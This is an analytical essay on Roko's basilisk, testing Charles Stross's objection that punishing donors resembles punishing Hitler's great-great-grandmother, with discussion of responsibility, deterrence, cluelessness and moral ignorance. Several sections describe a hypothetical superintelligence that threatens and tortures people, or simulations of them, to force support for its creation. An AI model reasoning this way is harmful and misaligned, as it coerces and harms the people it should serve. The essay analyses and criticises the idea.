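# Punishing Ancestors Who Could Not Have Helped: Roko's Basilisk and Hitler's Great-Great-Grandmother

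## The basilisk argument and the objection from Hitler's ancestor

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did too little to bring it about. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. Many of the blog's early users were interested in superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's reasoning a person who merely hears the argument becomes a possible target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for years, which made it famous.

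In February 2013, the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross replied by comparing the punishment in Roko's scenario to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what would come of her having a child. The comparison raises an old question in ethics and law about whether anyone may punish a person for an outcome she could not foresee, could not prevent, or had only the slightest part in.

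### Roko's post

Roko was writing for people who gave money, or felt that they ought to, to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation that wanted the first superintelligence to be benevolent. His basilisk post appeared on 23 July under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he had published a post the day before about how hard good altruists find it to give everything to the cause without neglecting the people close to them. The basilisk post describes a benevolent AI that pursues what humanity values, with room for those values to improve over time. Yudkowsky had named this goal "coherent extrapolated volition" and at the time had it in mind for a safe superintelligence.

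In numbered form, the argument has four premises:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would save lives on an enormous scale, so every day of delay costs lives. RationalWiki's account of the post puts the toll at more than 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million for a delay of one year.
2. Donors can hasten its arrival, and make a good outcome likelier, by paying for work on existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future). They would pay more if they expected punishment for holding back.
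3. The AI weighs total good against total harm, and the lives that such a threat would save outweigh the suffering of the people it would punish. The AI therefore commits itself to the threat.
4. The threat covers everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than the whole of their disposable income. Once the AI exists, it carries the threat out.

Roko put this forward as an "ominous possibility" and wrote only that the AI "may" have made such a commitment.

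The third premise requires the AI to threaten people who made their choices before it existed. Roko relied on prediction to explain how this could work. LessWrong's wiki illustrates the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows what he will do before anyone runs him. If she is also sure that someone will run him one day, she has a reason to leave him the money. Yudkowsky attacked the argument by questioning whether Bob would still have a reason to follow through once Alice had made her choice.

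The AI could punish a donor directly if she were still alive when it arrived. If she had died, it would have to punish a simulated copy of her, made from whatever data survived. The anthropologist Beth Singler describes both cases in *dont read this post* (2016), where the simulations are perfect. The threat to punish a copy frightens a living donor only if she regards the copy's pain as her own, which Yudkowsky's view of personal identity implied she should. Otherwise, she has much less to fear for herself, although the copy would still suffer.

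People who had never heard of existential risks would be exempt from punishment. Roko wrote that the AI might "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks", while people who were ignoring the problem could look forward to "a world of fun and plenty". These two descriptions are not quite consistent, since a person may know of a danger and ignore it, but both spare someone who has never heard of it. The AI would punish people already working or giving to reduce the risks, and Roko suggested that it might punish "the least generous half" of them. A woman who gave away a third of her income might therefore suffer while her neighbour, who had never thought about the risks, lived in paradise.

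The AI would exempt the ignorant because a threat can influence only someone who anticipates it, not because the AI is merciful. Punishing them would add to the suffering in the world without achieving anything. According to LessWrong's wiki, the same reasoning led Roko to claim that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about his argument, because they had a better chance of working out how it would behave. Knowledge matters in his argument because it determines whether the threat can influence a person at all, rather than how much blame she deserves, as in ordinary moral judgement.

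Retellings often omit Roko's exemption for people who knew nothing of the AI. In Felton's popular account, *Roko's Basilisk* (2025), the AI may punish people who knew of it more harshly than people who didn't, so ignorance reduces the punishment instead of preventing it. RationalWiki's article had much the same wording in a copy that a blogger posted as *Roko's basilisk* (2013) on 23 February 2013, the same day as Stross's post. Nobody has shown that Stross worked from that version, but the difference still matters to his objection, because the woman in his comparison knew nothing of her descendant and Roko's own version exempts people who know nothing.

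Roko also conceded that punishing the donors would be unjust, calling it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Its critics have long objected that it would allow someone to harm an innocent person whenever enough other people gained by it. Roko assumed that the AI would reason this way.

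Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), points out that many later writers took Roko's post as a demand for donations, when Roko had drawn the opposite conclusion. A commenter objected at the time that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than more money. Roko agreed and put himself "on the side of the mob with pitchforks"; he wanted the institute to choose a design that could not use such threats. Bensinger attributes the misreading to a logical error. Roko claimed that if people build this kind of AI, it will torture donors who gave too little. Readers who assume that somebody will build the AI see this as a reason to donate, but Roko assumed that the torture was intolerable and inferred that nobody should build the AI.

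### Stross's comparison

RationalWiki quotes one sentence from Stross's post, "Roko's Basilisk Wants YOU", and paraphrases the reasoning around it, in a part of its article meant to calm readers whom the basilisk has frightened. In the paraphrase, Stross begins by noting that many people who expect a superintelligence expect it to grow out of a seed AI, a first system that improves itself or builds successors. Humans would write the seed, the seed would design a better system, that system would design a better one again, and the AI with the power to punish anybody would come at the end of the series. Present-day humans would then contribute only very indirectly to its existence.

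A donor is even further removed. Suppose that her money pays a programmer's salary for a month, that he writes a small piece of the seed, and that the twentieth system in the line is the one that punishes people. Her donation is separated from that system by the programmer's work, the work of all his colleagues, the seed, and eighteen systems designed by software. Holding her deeply responsible for when the twentieth system appeared would resemble punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for lacking "the foresight to refrain from giving birth", a phrase RationalWiki quotes from Stross. Her child was Hitler's great-grandfather, and three more births had to follow, the last of them Hitler's, each involving another parent she did not choose.

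Stross's objection is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a principle because it leads to a result that nobody can accept. The principle he attacks would be roughly that others may punish a person for conduct that made a difference to whether or when something came about. The conduct of Hitler's great-great-grandmother made a difference to whether Hitler was born, so by this principle a court could have sentenced her for it. Since that is absurd, we must reject the principle, along with any case for punishing donors that depends on it.

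One can resist a reductio by accepting the absurd result, which few people will want to do here, or by denying that one relied on the principle. A defender of Roko can do the second, because Roko's argument includes a clause about knowledge and does not claim that the donors are to blame. Stross's comparison counts against anyone who thinks the punishment would be fair, but it is less clear how much it troubles someone who thinks only that it would work.

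Stross also conflates two defences, though either can hold without the other. The point about the seed AI concerns distance, since present humans are far back in the chain. The quoted words concern foresight, since the great-great-grandmother could not have known what would follow. A remote effect can be foreseeable, as when a forester plants oaks to be felled in a hundred and fifty years. And a man who holds the street door open for a stranger may unknowingly let in a burglar, even though his act is a very close cause of the break-in.

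### Responsibility and its conditions

The comparison depends on distinguishing two senses of "responsible". Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they were part of what caused it, whether or not they are to blame. A careful driver who hits a child running out from between two parked vans is causally responsible for the child's injuries. Someone is morally responsible for an act or its outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. The driver would also be morally responsible if he had been reading a message on his phone, even if the car's speed and the child's injuries were the same.

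It takes very little to be causally responsible for something. Parents have some causal responsibility for everything their child ever does, and so do the friend who introduced them and the railway clerk who seated them in the same carriage. Philosophers commonly require two further conditions before they blame someone for an outcome that person helped cause.

The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered. For example, a woman might miss a job interview because her train is stuck in a tunnel for an hour. She could have sat in a different carriage or read a different newspaper, but once the train had stopped, none of her choices could get her there on time. The employer could fairly blame her if she had left too late for any train to get her there on time.

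The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what was at stake. If a host serves walnut cake to a guest who has never mentioned an allergy, and the guest falls ill, most people would not blame the host, even though he caused the illness and could easily have served something else. They would blame him if the guest had told him about the allergy a week earlier and he had forgotten. He would be no more aware of the danger when he served the cake, but he should have known about it. People disagree about the "should have known" part of the condition because it requires a judgment about how much a person ought to have found out.

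A person may meet one of the two conditions without the other. The host in the first version of the story had control but lacked knowledge. A passenger who sees that the driver has fallen asleep, but cannot reach the wheel, has knowledge without control. This matters for the basilisk because Roko mentions only what donors knew in his fourth premise. In his second, he assumes that their money would make a difference, and Stross's point about the seed AI casts doubt on how much difference it would make.

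### Desert, deterrence and a rule that comes late

Even when a person is to blame, punishing her still needs a justification. One is desert, the idea that what she did justifies the punishment, whether or not it does any good. Suppose a girl smashes a window on purpose while her brother only watches. If their mother stops the girl's pocket money and not her brother's, simply because the girl did it, she is going by desert. Another justification is deterrence, the idea that punishment is justified because the threat of it changes what people do. A town sets a fine for driving in the bus lane to keep drivers out, and if the threat worked perfectly, the town would never collect a fine.

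Desert and deterrence usually justify the same punishments, so nobody has to choose between them. They conflict when threatening innocent people would be effective, or when punishing a guilty person could not influence anyone. Roko's remark about injustice belongs to the first kind of case. He gave up desert in a single clause and based his whole argument on deterrence.

Deterrence depends on timing, and in the basilisk story the punishment comes after the omission, just as a prison sentence comes after a theft. A potential donor keeps her money in 2010, the AI comes into existence in, say, 2060, and in 2061 it punishes her or her reconstruction. This order is easy to get wrong because the story is sometimes told in language that sounds like time travel, as when RationalWiki writes of an AI that "might retroactively punish" people by "reaching back" into its past.

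Only the rule is retroactive, meaning that it covers acts done before anyone had made it or could know of it. In 2010 no law obliged anyone to hand over all her disposable income, and the authority that would one day demand it did not exist. The AI would make its rule in 2060 and apply it to conduct fifty years old, as if a town council in June banned watering lawns and fined everyone who had watered in May. Roko's clause about knowledge is partly an attempt to escape the charge of retroactivity, since the donors he picks out are supposed to be able to work out the rule beforehand, like a resident who heard in April that the council meant to backdate its ban. This leaves open whether anybody in 2010 could know the intentions of a future superintelligence as well as that resident knew the council's.

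The fines in June cannot put back the water that people used in May. They may save water next summer if residents learn from them, and they might have saved some in May if enough people had expected them. An AI that already exists is in the council's position, except that it wanted to hasten its own creation, and nobody can do that any more. States and courts have been in a similar position when they tried people under rules made after the act, or punished offenders' relatives who had no part in the crimes. In each case, we can ask whether the person could deserve the punishment, given what she did, knew and could have changed, and whether it could do the punisher any good.

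## Hitler's great-great-grandmother

Stross did not name the great-great-grandmother in his comparison, and a person can have up to eight. Hitler's ancestors were mostly country people from the Waldviertel, a district in the north-west of Lower Austria, and little is recorded about most of his great-great-grandmothers beyond a few dates.

### The eight women

Familypedia's *Adolf Hitler (1889 1945)*, a page on a genealogy wiki that any user can edit, lists fifteen of Hitler's sixteen great-great-grandparents. The missing one is Anna Maria Göschl's mother, and another great-great-grandmother appears without a surname. The dates need some caution because the page puts Göschl's birth in 1767, while other accounts put it in 1760.

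| Great-great-grandmother | Dates | Her child in Hitler's line |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Maria, surname unknown | 1725–1810 | Martin Hiedler |
| Name unknown | unknown | Anna Maria Göschl |
| Theresia Sillip | 1722–1814 | Johannes Schickelgruber |
| Gertraut Hagen | 1741–1789 | Theresia Pfeisinger |
| Theresia Ledermüller | 1761–1825 | Laurenz Pölzl |
| Anna Maria Stumpner | 1770–1842 | Juliana Walli |
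| Anna Maria Göschl | 1767–1854 | Johann Nepomuk Hiedler |
| Theresia Hinterlechner | 1763–1839 | Eva Maria Decker |

The woman Stross describes gives birth to "a monster's great-grandfather", so she must be one of the four whose child in the table is a son. Göschl is one of them, and she appears in the table twice because she was Hitler's ancestor on both sides. Her son Johann Nepomuk was the grandfather of Hitler's mother, Klara, making Göschl Hitler's great-great-grandmother. Another son, Johann Georg, was officially the father of Hitler's father, Alois, making her Hitler's great-grandmother as well.

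Nobody knows for certain who Alois's father was. Maria Anna Schicklgruber, an unmarried peasant woman of forty-two, gave birth to him in 1837, and the priest left the space for the father's name blank. Five years later she married Johann Georg Hiedler, a journeyman miller, who never adopted the boy. Johann Georg's brother, Johann Nepomuk, raised him. In 1876, nineteen years after Johann Georg died, Johann Nepomuk brought three witnesses to swear that his brother had acknowledged Alois as his son, and the parish priest altered the register. Some historians suspect that Johann Nepomuk was the father himself and could not admit it because he was married.

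Another account, a rumour, placed the father outside the family. In 1946, while awaiting execution, Hitler's former lawyer Hans Frank wrote that Maria Anna had become pregnant when she was working for a Jewish household in Graz. Historians found no evidence for the story. In 2025 the geneticist Turi King tested blood from a sofa in Hitler's study. Its Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, matched that of a relative in the Hiedler male line. The match rules out a father from outside the family but doesn't show which brother was the father.

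Stross's comparison doesn't depend on which brother fathered Alois. Johann Georg and Johann Nepomuk had the same grandparents, so the eight women in the table are the same either way. If another man had fathered him, the women in the first two rows would be different.

### Anna Maria Göschl in 1807

Göschl is the best test of the comparison because she came closer to Hitler than any of the others. She spent her last years in Johann Nepomuk's house in the village of Spital, where Alois was growing up, and she or her son may have taken him in. If she has an excuse, so do the other seven. The act in question is giving birth to Johann Nepomuk on 19 March 1807, when she was about forty, or forty-six if the earlier date for her own birth is right.

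Göschl was causally responsible for Hitler's existence. Without her son Johann Nepomuk there would have been no Johanna, born in 1830, no Klara, born in 1860, and no Adolf. But many other people were causally responsible in the same way. From Hitler's parents back to his great-great-grandparents, his family tree has thirty places, and leaving any one of them empty would have prevented his birth. So would much smaller changes. If a neighbour had kept Göschl's husband talking at market on a particular evening in 1806, she might have conceived a different child, or none, in which case the neighbour would have prevented Hitler's birth.

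Her giving birth was also far from sufficient for what Hitler did. He needed a lost war, a party, a president willing to appoint him chancellor in 1933, and a vast number of people willing to carry out his orders. At most, she was necessary for the part of the catastrophe that would not have happened without him. Nobody can say how large that part was, because we don't know what would have happened under another leader.

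It is less clear whether she met the control condition. A farmer's wife in a Catholic village in 1806 had no reliable contraception and little standing to refuse her husband, so we should not assume she freely chose to have a third son. She could perhaps have stayed single as a young woman, as many servants and farmhands did. Any of these choices would have prevented Hitler from existing, whereas the choices of the passenger in the stuck train made no difference.

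Even so, she controlled only part of what happened. A man drawing a ticket from a drum can draw number 417, in the sense that the ticket is there and nothing stops him, but he cannot draw it on purpose. Similarly, Göschl could perhaps decide whether to have another child, but she had no way to tell one possible child from another, so she could not use her control over Hitler's existence to avoid having a murderous descendant.

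She certainly fails the knowledge condition. Hitler was born eighty-two years after her son. Unlike the host who forgot his guest's allergy, she had not overlooked anything, because in 1807 there was nothing about Hitler to find. Living with Alois did not help her foresee Hitler either, since Alois was seventeen when she died in December 1854 and Klara would not be born for another six years.

Her ignorance therefore gives her an excellent excuse. Her lack of control strengthens it a little, though much of that lack comes from her ignorance.

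### Three readings of the objection

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives Stross's point in two sentences. They allow three readings of the ancestor objection, the claim that punishing a donor would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother. On the foresight reading, the punishment is wrong because she could not have known what her act would lead to. On the control reading, it is wrong because she could not have prevented the outcome. On the remoteness reading, it is wrong because her part in the outcome was too indirect.

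Stross's phrase "the foresight to refrain" favours the foresight reading. It offers little support for the control reading, since "refrain" suggests that the great-great-grandmother could have done otherwise. The remoteness reading comes from his point about the seed AI.

One can test the readings by changing one fact about her at a time.

Suppose a reliable oracle tells her in 1806 that a son conceived that summer will have a great-grandson who murders millions, and that no other child of hers will. She has the son anyway. She is still just as many generations from Hitler, but many people would now think that she did something terrible, or at least that she had a strong reason to wait until autumn. Her distance from the crimes no longer seems much of an excuse. Someone could still reply that the crimes were Hitler's and that a woman may have children whatever they go on to do. That reply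 depends on who committed the crimes, so it would be equally good if she were Hitler's mother.

Hitler's mother, Klara, was three generations closer to him than Göschl, but when she gave birth to him in April 1889 she was just as ignorant of what he would do. Nobody thinks she deserved punishment for giving birth to him. She has the same excuse as Göschl, and it is just as good.

Finally, suppose Göschl heard the oracle, but a husband she could not escape forced the pregnancy on her. Nobody would blame her, so lack of control can be enough to excuse someone. But this case differs from the one Stross described.

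Göschl may still be excused because other people's choices came between her and the deaths. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a later person's free and deliberate act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. The fire is about to die out when a second man, acting on his own, pours petrol on it. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not. On this principle, the free choices of Hitler and everyone who obeyed him excuse Göschl. They also excuse Klara, so the excuse doesn't depend on the number of generations.

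Stross's point about the seed AI depends on a donor being too far back in the chain, but Hitler's great-great-grandmother illustrates this poorly because her real excuse is that she knew nothing of what would follow. A donor who has read Roko's post cannot use that excuse without further argument. It is also unclear whether the links between a donor and the punishing AI would break the chain as a free person's choices do, because some of those links are programmers but the later ones are programs designing other programs.

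### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference between Göschl and the people Roko's AI would punish is foresight. She knew nothing of Hitler, whereas the donors had heard about existential risks. Roko's rule exempts the ignorant, so it rules out the punishment that Stross presents as an absurd consequence of the argument.

The donors had heard that a certain kind of AI might exist and might punish them, which told them much less than a reliable oracle would have. RationalWiki compares a human trying to model a superintelligence to an ant trying to model a human. Whether people alive now can plead ignorance after all depends on how far such a warning counts as knowledge.

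Göschl also acted, while the donors failed to act. Many people think it worse to cause a harm than to let one happen, and on that view the donors have the better excuse. Blaming people for omissions is also difficult, because everyone is always failing to do countless things. If a neighbour promises to water someone's tomatoes and forgets, people say that his failure killed them. They do not say this of the mayor, who did not water them either but had never promised to. To hold a donor responsible for a late AI, one would have to show that she had a duty to fund it, something like the neighbour's duty to water the tomatoes. Roko's argument does not establish such a duty, but the AI it describes would punish people as though they had one.

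The outcomes differ too. Göschl's act contributed to the existence of a man who caused enormous harm, whereas the donors' omission delays an AI that is supposed to do enormous good. People who die during the delay die of illness, hunger, accidents and old age, which the donor did not cause. For a utilitarian this hardly matters, because a death that someone could have prevented counts the same as a death that someone caused. At 150,000 deaths a day, between one and two people die during each second of delay. If one counts this way, a donor whose gift would have brought the AI forward by a minute would be responsible for about a hundred deaths.

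The donors are easier to blame than Göschl because of what they knew, but harder to blame because they only withheld money from a good cause. Rejecting the comparison therefore does not show that the donors are guilty.

A closer parallel would be a town that needs a hospital. The governors appeal for money, but some townspeople hear the appeal and keep their savings. The hospital opens a year late, patients die in the meantime, and the governors then fine everyone who heard the appeal and gave less than they could have. Most people would call the fines unjust, since giving wasn't compulsory. But they would not find them absurd, as they would the trial of Göschl, and they might see why a governor planning a second hospital would be tempted to impose them. Stross's comparison is convincing in large part because the punishment it describes is absurd, and punishment is no longer absurd in that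 way when the people facing it have heard the appeal.

### The bandit and the rescuer

Two philosophers had already used Hitler as an example in asking how unforeseeable consequences affect the judgement of an act. Both were discussing consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Utilitarianism is the best-known version.

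J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian philosopher, described a rescue in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism. In 1938 a man jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden, where Hitler had his mountain house, and saves a drowning stranger who turns out to be Hitler. On Smart's view the rescuer did the wrong thing, because the world would have gone better if he had not saved Hitler.

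Smart calls an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results, and "rational" if it was likely to do so on the evidence the agent had. He uses "good" and "bad" only for people and their motives. The rescuer therefore acted wrongly, but rationally and from a good motive. His act was rational because a drowning stranger is unlikely to be a dictator. Smart would have praised him, and even given him a medal, because the wish to save lives usually leads to right acts and praise encourages it in others.

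Smart followed the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in separating the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising or blaming it. Praise and blame are also acts, so a utilitarian judges them by what they achieve. Göschl may have acted wrongly, in Smart's sense, by having Johann Nepomuk, if the world would have been better without Hitler. Blaming her would still be pointless, because it would only discourage people from having children, and most children do not have a descendant like Hitler.

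Smart would not blame her, because blaming her would do no good. Most people would instead say that she does not deserve blame because she could not have known. On Smart's reasoning, he would have to blame her if doing so somehow became useful enough. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had described a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart admitted that a utilitarian would have to approve if the facts really were like that, and that he disliked this conclusion. Roko gave his AI the same kind of reasoning, with the donors in place of the innocent man.

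The other case comes from James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Lenman, a British philosopher, imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. The bandit has killed everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, whom he spares on a compassionate whim. She is a distant ancestor of Hitler. If consequences are all that matter, sparing her may have been worse than any of the killings.

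The two cases are at opposite extremes of distance from Hitler. The rescuer pulls him out of the water a year before the war, when Hitler is already a dictator. The bandit acts nearly two thousand years before Hitler's birth, or about seventy generations if a generation lasts a little under thirty years. Göschl falls between them. None of the three knows of any reason to act differently, and hardly anybody would blame any of them for Hitler's crimes. The rescuer's closeness to Hitler doesn't weaken his excuse. This again supports the foresight reading, since the verdict stays the same even though the distance varies enormously.

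### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Lenman cared more about whether consequentialism can guide action than about blame. The Hitler case is a vivid example of a general problem. Sparing or killing a person who may have children changes who is born afterwards. Those people marry others who would otherwise have married someone else, and within a few centuries the population is largely different from what it would have been. People can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects. If rightness depends on all of them, the bandit had no idea whether mercy was right, and neither does anyone else who saves a life or has a child.

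Shared ancestry makes the problem worse. Seventy generations back, a family tree has 2⁷⁰ places for ancestors, which is more than a billion trillion, so the same people must fill many of them. A woman who lived in southern Germany at that time and still had descendants in 1889 would very probably have been an ancestor of a great many Europeans, including Hitler's victims and the soldiers who fought him. By sparing her, the bandit helped to bring about all of their lives, and nobody could work out whether the overall result was good or bad.

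A consequentialist might answer that the unknown effects cancel out. Lenman replied that there is no reason to expect the actual effects to cancel, since two long and different histories are very unlikely to be equally good. The consequentialist can instead appeal to probabilities, treating unknown good and bad effects as equally likely. This relies on a principle of indifference, by which people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no reason to favor one over another. Philosophers have long disputed that principle.

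Lenman argued that, even if one grants this, the remaining reason is very weak. He compared it to choosing between two plans for the Normandy landings when the only known difference is that one will leave a dog with a broken leg. The dog's injury is a reason to prefer the other plan, but it seems almost frivolous beside everything else that depends on the choice. The bandit's reason to spare the woman would be equally weak if it only broke a tie between two possible courses of world history.

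Yet the bandit's reason to spare her does not seem feeble. Lenman concluded that it cannot come from trying to make all of history go as well as possible. On his view, under ordinary morality people should care about the consequences they can reasonably foresee, and justifying this does not require a forecast of all the others. The bandit did well to spare the woman, and he is not responsible for Hitler. One can say much the same of Göschl.

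The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves replied on behalf of consequentialism in *Cluelessness* (2016). She distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cases, any unforeseeable effect that one act might have is just as likely to follow from the alternative. For example, helping an old woman across the road changes the timing of everything she and others do afterwards. This might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving her to cross alone, and with equal likelihood. Greaves argued that in such cases a person may treat the unforeseeable effects as balanced and decide on the foreseeable ones.

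In the bandit's choice, for example, let *f* be the foreseeable gain from sparing the woman, which is two lives if we count her unborn child. Let *U* be the unforeseeable difference, in lives, between sparing her and killing her. The total difference is *f* + *U*. If *U* is as likely to be any given number of lives lost as the same number saved, its average is zero, so the expected gain from sparing her is *f*, or two lives.

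To see why Lenman and Greaves disagree, suppose, using invented numbers, that *U* is equally likely to fall anywhere between ten million lives lost and ten million lives saved. The chance that mercy turns out better overall is then 0.5000001, barely better than a coin toss, which is Lenman's worry. But the expected gain is still two lives, which Greaves considers enough reason for a consequentialist to be merciful. Lenman's complaint about the broken leg remains, because someone may accept the calculation and still feel that it gives the wrong reason for sparing a pregnant woman.

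Complex cases are harder because a person has reasons to expect large indirect effects in more than one direction and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's examples include giving to charities that save children's lives. Such gifts may change the size of a population, which may help or harm later generations in ways that people have studied but cannot add up. The unknowns are no longer symmetrical, so one cannot assume they cancel out. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that people are not even aware of many of the outcomes they would need to weigh, and that someone trying to do the most good impartially may often have no grounds for preferring one act to another.

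Göschl's case is simple in Greaves's sense. Nothing in 1806 suggested that her next child was more likely than a neighbour's to have a tyrant among his descendants, or that staying childless was safer for the world. On Greaves's view, she could ignore the matter and have her son. If DiGiovanni's doubts apply to her case too, she had no impartial reason to refrain, so nobody could fairly blame her on that view either. The donors' case is more likely to be complex. They had arguments that their money would hasten a benevolent AI, and they could find arguments that it would hasten a dangerous one. A consequentialist who acquits Göschl on Greaves's grounds would therefore need a separate argument to acquit the donors.

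### Why injustice is not enough

Göschl's case shows that a person can be necessary for a terrible outcome and still deserve no punishment for it. Someone who thinks causal responsibility is enough for blame has no good reply to her case.

Roko had already conceded that punishing the donors would be unjust, so a proof of injustice raises no new objection to his argument. To conclude that the AI would not inflict the punishment, one also has to assume that an AI of this kind never punishes people undeservedly. Roko's AI would treat an undeserved punishment as one more harm to weigh against the lives saved.

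Many of his readers were used to calculations of this kind. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky had written at length about whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or for an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. He favoured the torture if the number was large enough. RationalWiki contrasts this with "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", Ursula Le Guin's story about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. Most people who read the story do not want to live there. Stross's comparison should persuade those readers that the punishment is wrong, but someone who has already accepted the torture can agree that the punishment is unfair and continue with the calculation.

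One could object that an AI willing to do this would not be benevolent. Yudkowsky later took roughly this line. He said the probability that a "Friendly AI" would torture people for not helping it to exist is about zero, and that if he had expected a design to behave that way he would "just build a different AI instead". On this view, the injustice gives the builders a reason to reject the design. Roko agreed with that much, since he wanted the institute to change its plans. But his claim was about what an AI of the original design would do, and the argument that nobody ought to build it does not refute that claim.

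The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports commenters' objection that the AI would have no real reason to carry out its threat. If they are right, the punishment would achieve nothing, and even a utilitarian with no interest in desert would condemn the suffering it caused. The ancestor objection defeats Roko's argument only when combined with this one.

Punishing Göschl would be both undeserved and useless. She knew nothing of Hitler or of anyone who might one day punish her for him, so she could not deserve punishment and no threat could have influenced her in 1806. Her example seems decisive because neither desert nor deterrence can justify punishing her. But the donors in Roko's story have heard of the threat, so it could deter them even if they did not deserve punishment.

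## An ancient slaveholder judged by later standards

The donors in Roko's story knew more than Göschl did, but many of them could still say in their defence that they saw no duty to give away everything they could spare, and that hardly anyone around them did either. A good test of this defence is someone who knew the facts, could have acted differently, and lacked only the moral standard by which later people condemn him.

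In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen argued that an ancient slaveholder may be blameless. His example is a slaveholding lord among the Hittites, who ruled much of present-day Turkey in the second millennium BC. In an earlier draft, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), the lord is a Sumerian who buys and sells debtors and prisoners of war, confines them, makes them work without pay, and splits up their families when it suits him. Everyone in his society agrees that it is bad to be a slave, just as it is bad to be ill, but it has never occurred to anyone that owning slaves is wrong.

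The lord has no false beliefs about the slaves themselves. Elizabeth Harman (2011) points out in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that this kind of slavery did not depend on believing that some group was inferior. A lord who lost a battle might become a slave himself. The slaveholding lord therefore suffers from moral ignorance (not knowing that an act is wrong), whereas the host who served walnut cake to an allergic guest suffered from factual ignorance. The lord also has control, since he could free his slaves tomorrow if he were willing to accept the loss.

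### Rosen's argument

Rosen begins with factual ignorance. In the draft, a walker called Ed strays onto private land. He is to blame for his ignorance, and so for the trespass, if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he looked out for signs and still missed them. He could have checked the boundaries at the municipal office before setting out, but nobody expects that of a walker. Rosen adds a version in which Ed unknowingly has a map of the boundaries in his backpack. He has no reason to look for it there, so he is still blameless. On Rosen's view, Ed's blame depends on what he had a duty to find out, which is much less than what he could have found out.

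Rosen extends this to moral ignorance. Harman reconstructs his argument, mainly from a paper he published in 2004, in roughly these steps:

1. A person who does wrong from ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as not asking a question or not stopping to think. Rosen holds that nobody can be to blame for a belief alone, because beliefs simply happen to people.
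3. Everyone who does wrong either acts from ignorance or knows at the time that he ought to act differently. Philosophers call the second case clear-eyed akrasia, from a Greek word for weakness of will.
4. All blame must therefore begin with a knowing wrong, which may be the act itself or something earlier that led to it.

In one of Rosen's examples of this tracing, a surgeon orders type A blood for a patient whose blood is type B. She thought she was ordering the right blood, so we have to ask why she was mistaken. She forgot to do the usual double-check of the chart. Since she was not thinking about the chart at all, this failure was also a case of ignorance, and we must look further back. If she knew that she often forgot charts and still decided not to ask a colleague to remind her, that decision could be the knowing wrong. If nobody could have predicted her lapse, there may be no knowing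 wrong, in which case she is blameless on Rosen's view.

The lord has not ignored any arguments against slavery, because nobody has offered him any, and he thinks about right and wrong as much as most people do. To see that slavery was wrong, he would have had to work out the case against it alone, which Rosen thinks would have taken a moral genius. Rosen allows that any rational being might be able to discover moral truths in principle, but the same is true of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody blames the mathematicians who failed to find it before Andrew Wiles did. Rosen concludes that the lord acted wrongly but that we should not resent him for it.

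The argument could excuse far more people than just the lord. In Rosen's draft, a woman called Bonnie steals a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it, but she doesn't think other people's needs matter much. Rosen counts this as moral ignorance too, because she underestimates how much those needs matter. By 2004 he had concluded that we never know that anyone is to blame for anything, because we can never be sure that a person knew he ought to act differently.

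Alexander Guerrero found a gap in the first step, and Harman illustrates it with two poisoners. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing for good reasons that it is sugar. Alice thinks the powder in her spoon is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and she puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. Neither woman knows she is using poison, but only Anne has an excuse. Ignorance alone therefore does not excuse, although a sincere false belief may. Rosen later accepted this about cases like Alice's. By the same reasoning, a lord who suspected slavery was wrong but still kept slaves could not plead ignorance.

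### Ignorance that people choose to keep

In "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994), Michele Moody-Adams attacked this kind of excuse before Rosen wrote about it. Affected ignorance is ignorance that a person chooses to bring about or keep. Moody-Adams observes that people often claim a culture made its members unable to see a wrong when the only evidence is that they did not see it. People who refused to look would also have failed to see it. Slaveholders had a strong motive for refusing, since they lived off their slaves' work. Paul Benson sets out her case and replies to it in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001).

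She also denies that a culture can be blamed in place of its members. A practice such as slavery survives only because individuals choose to continue it. She warns that excusing our ancestors encourages us to think too well of them and forget that ordinary, decent people can do terrible things.

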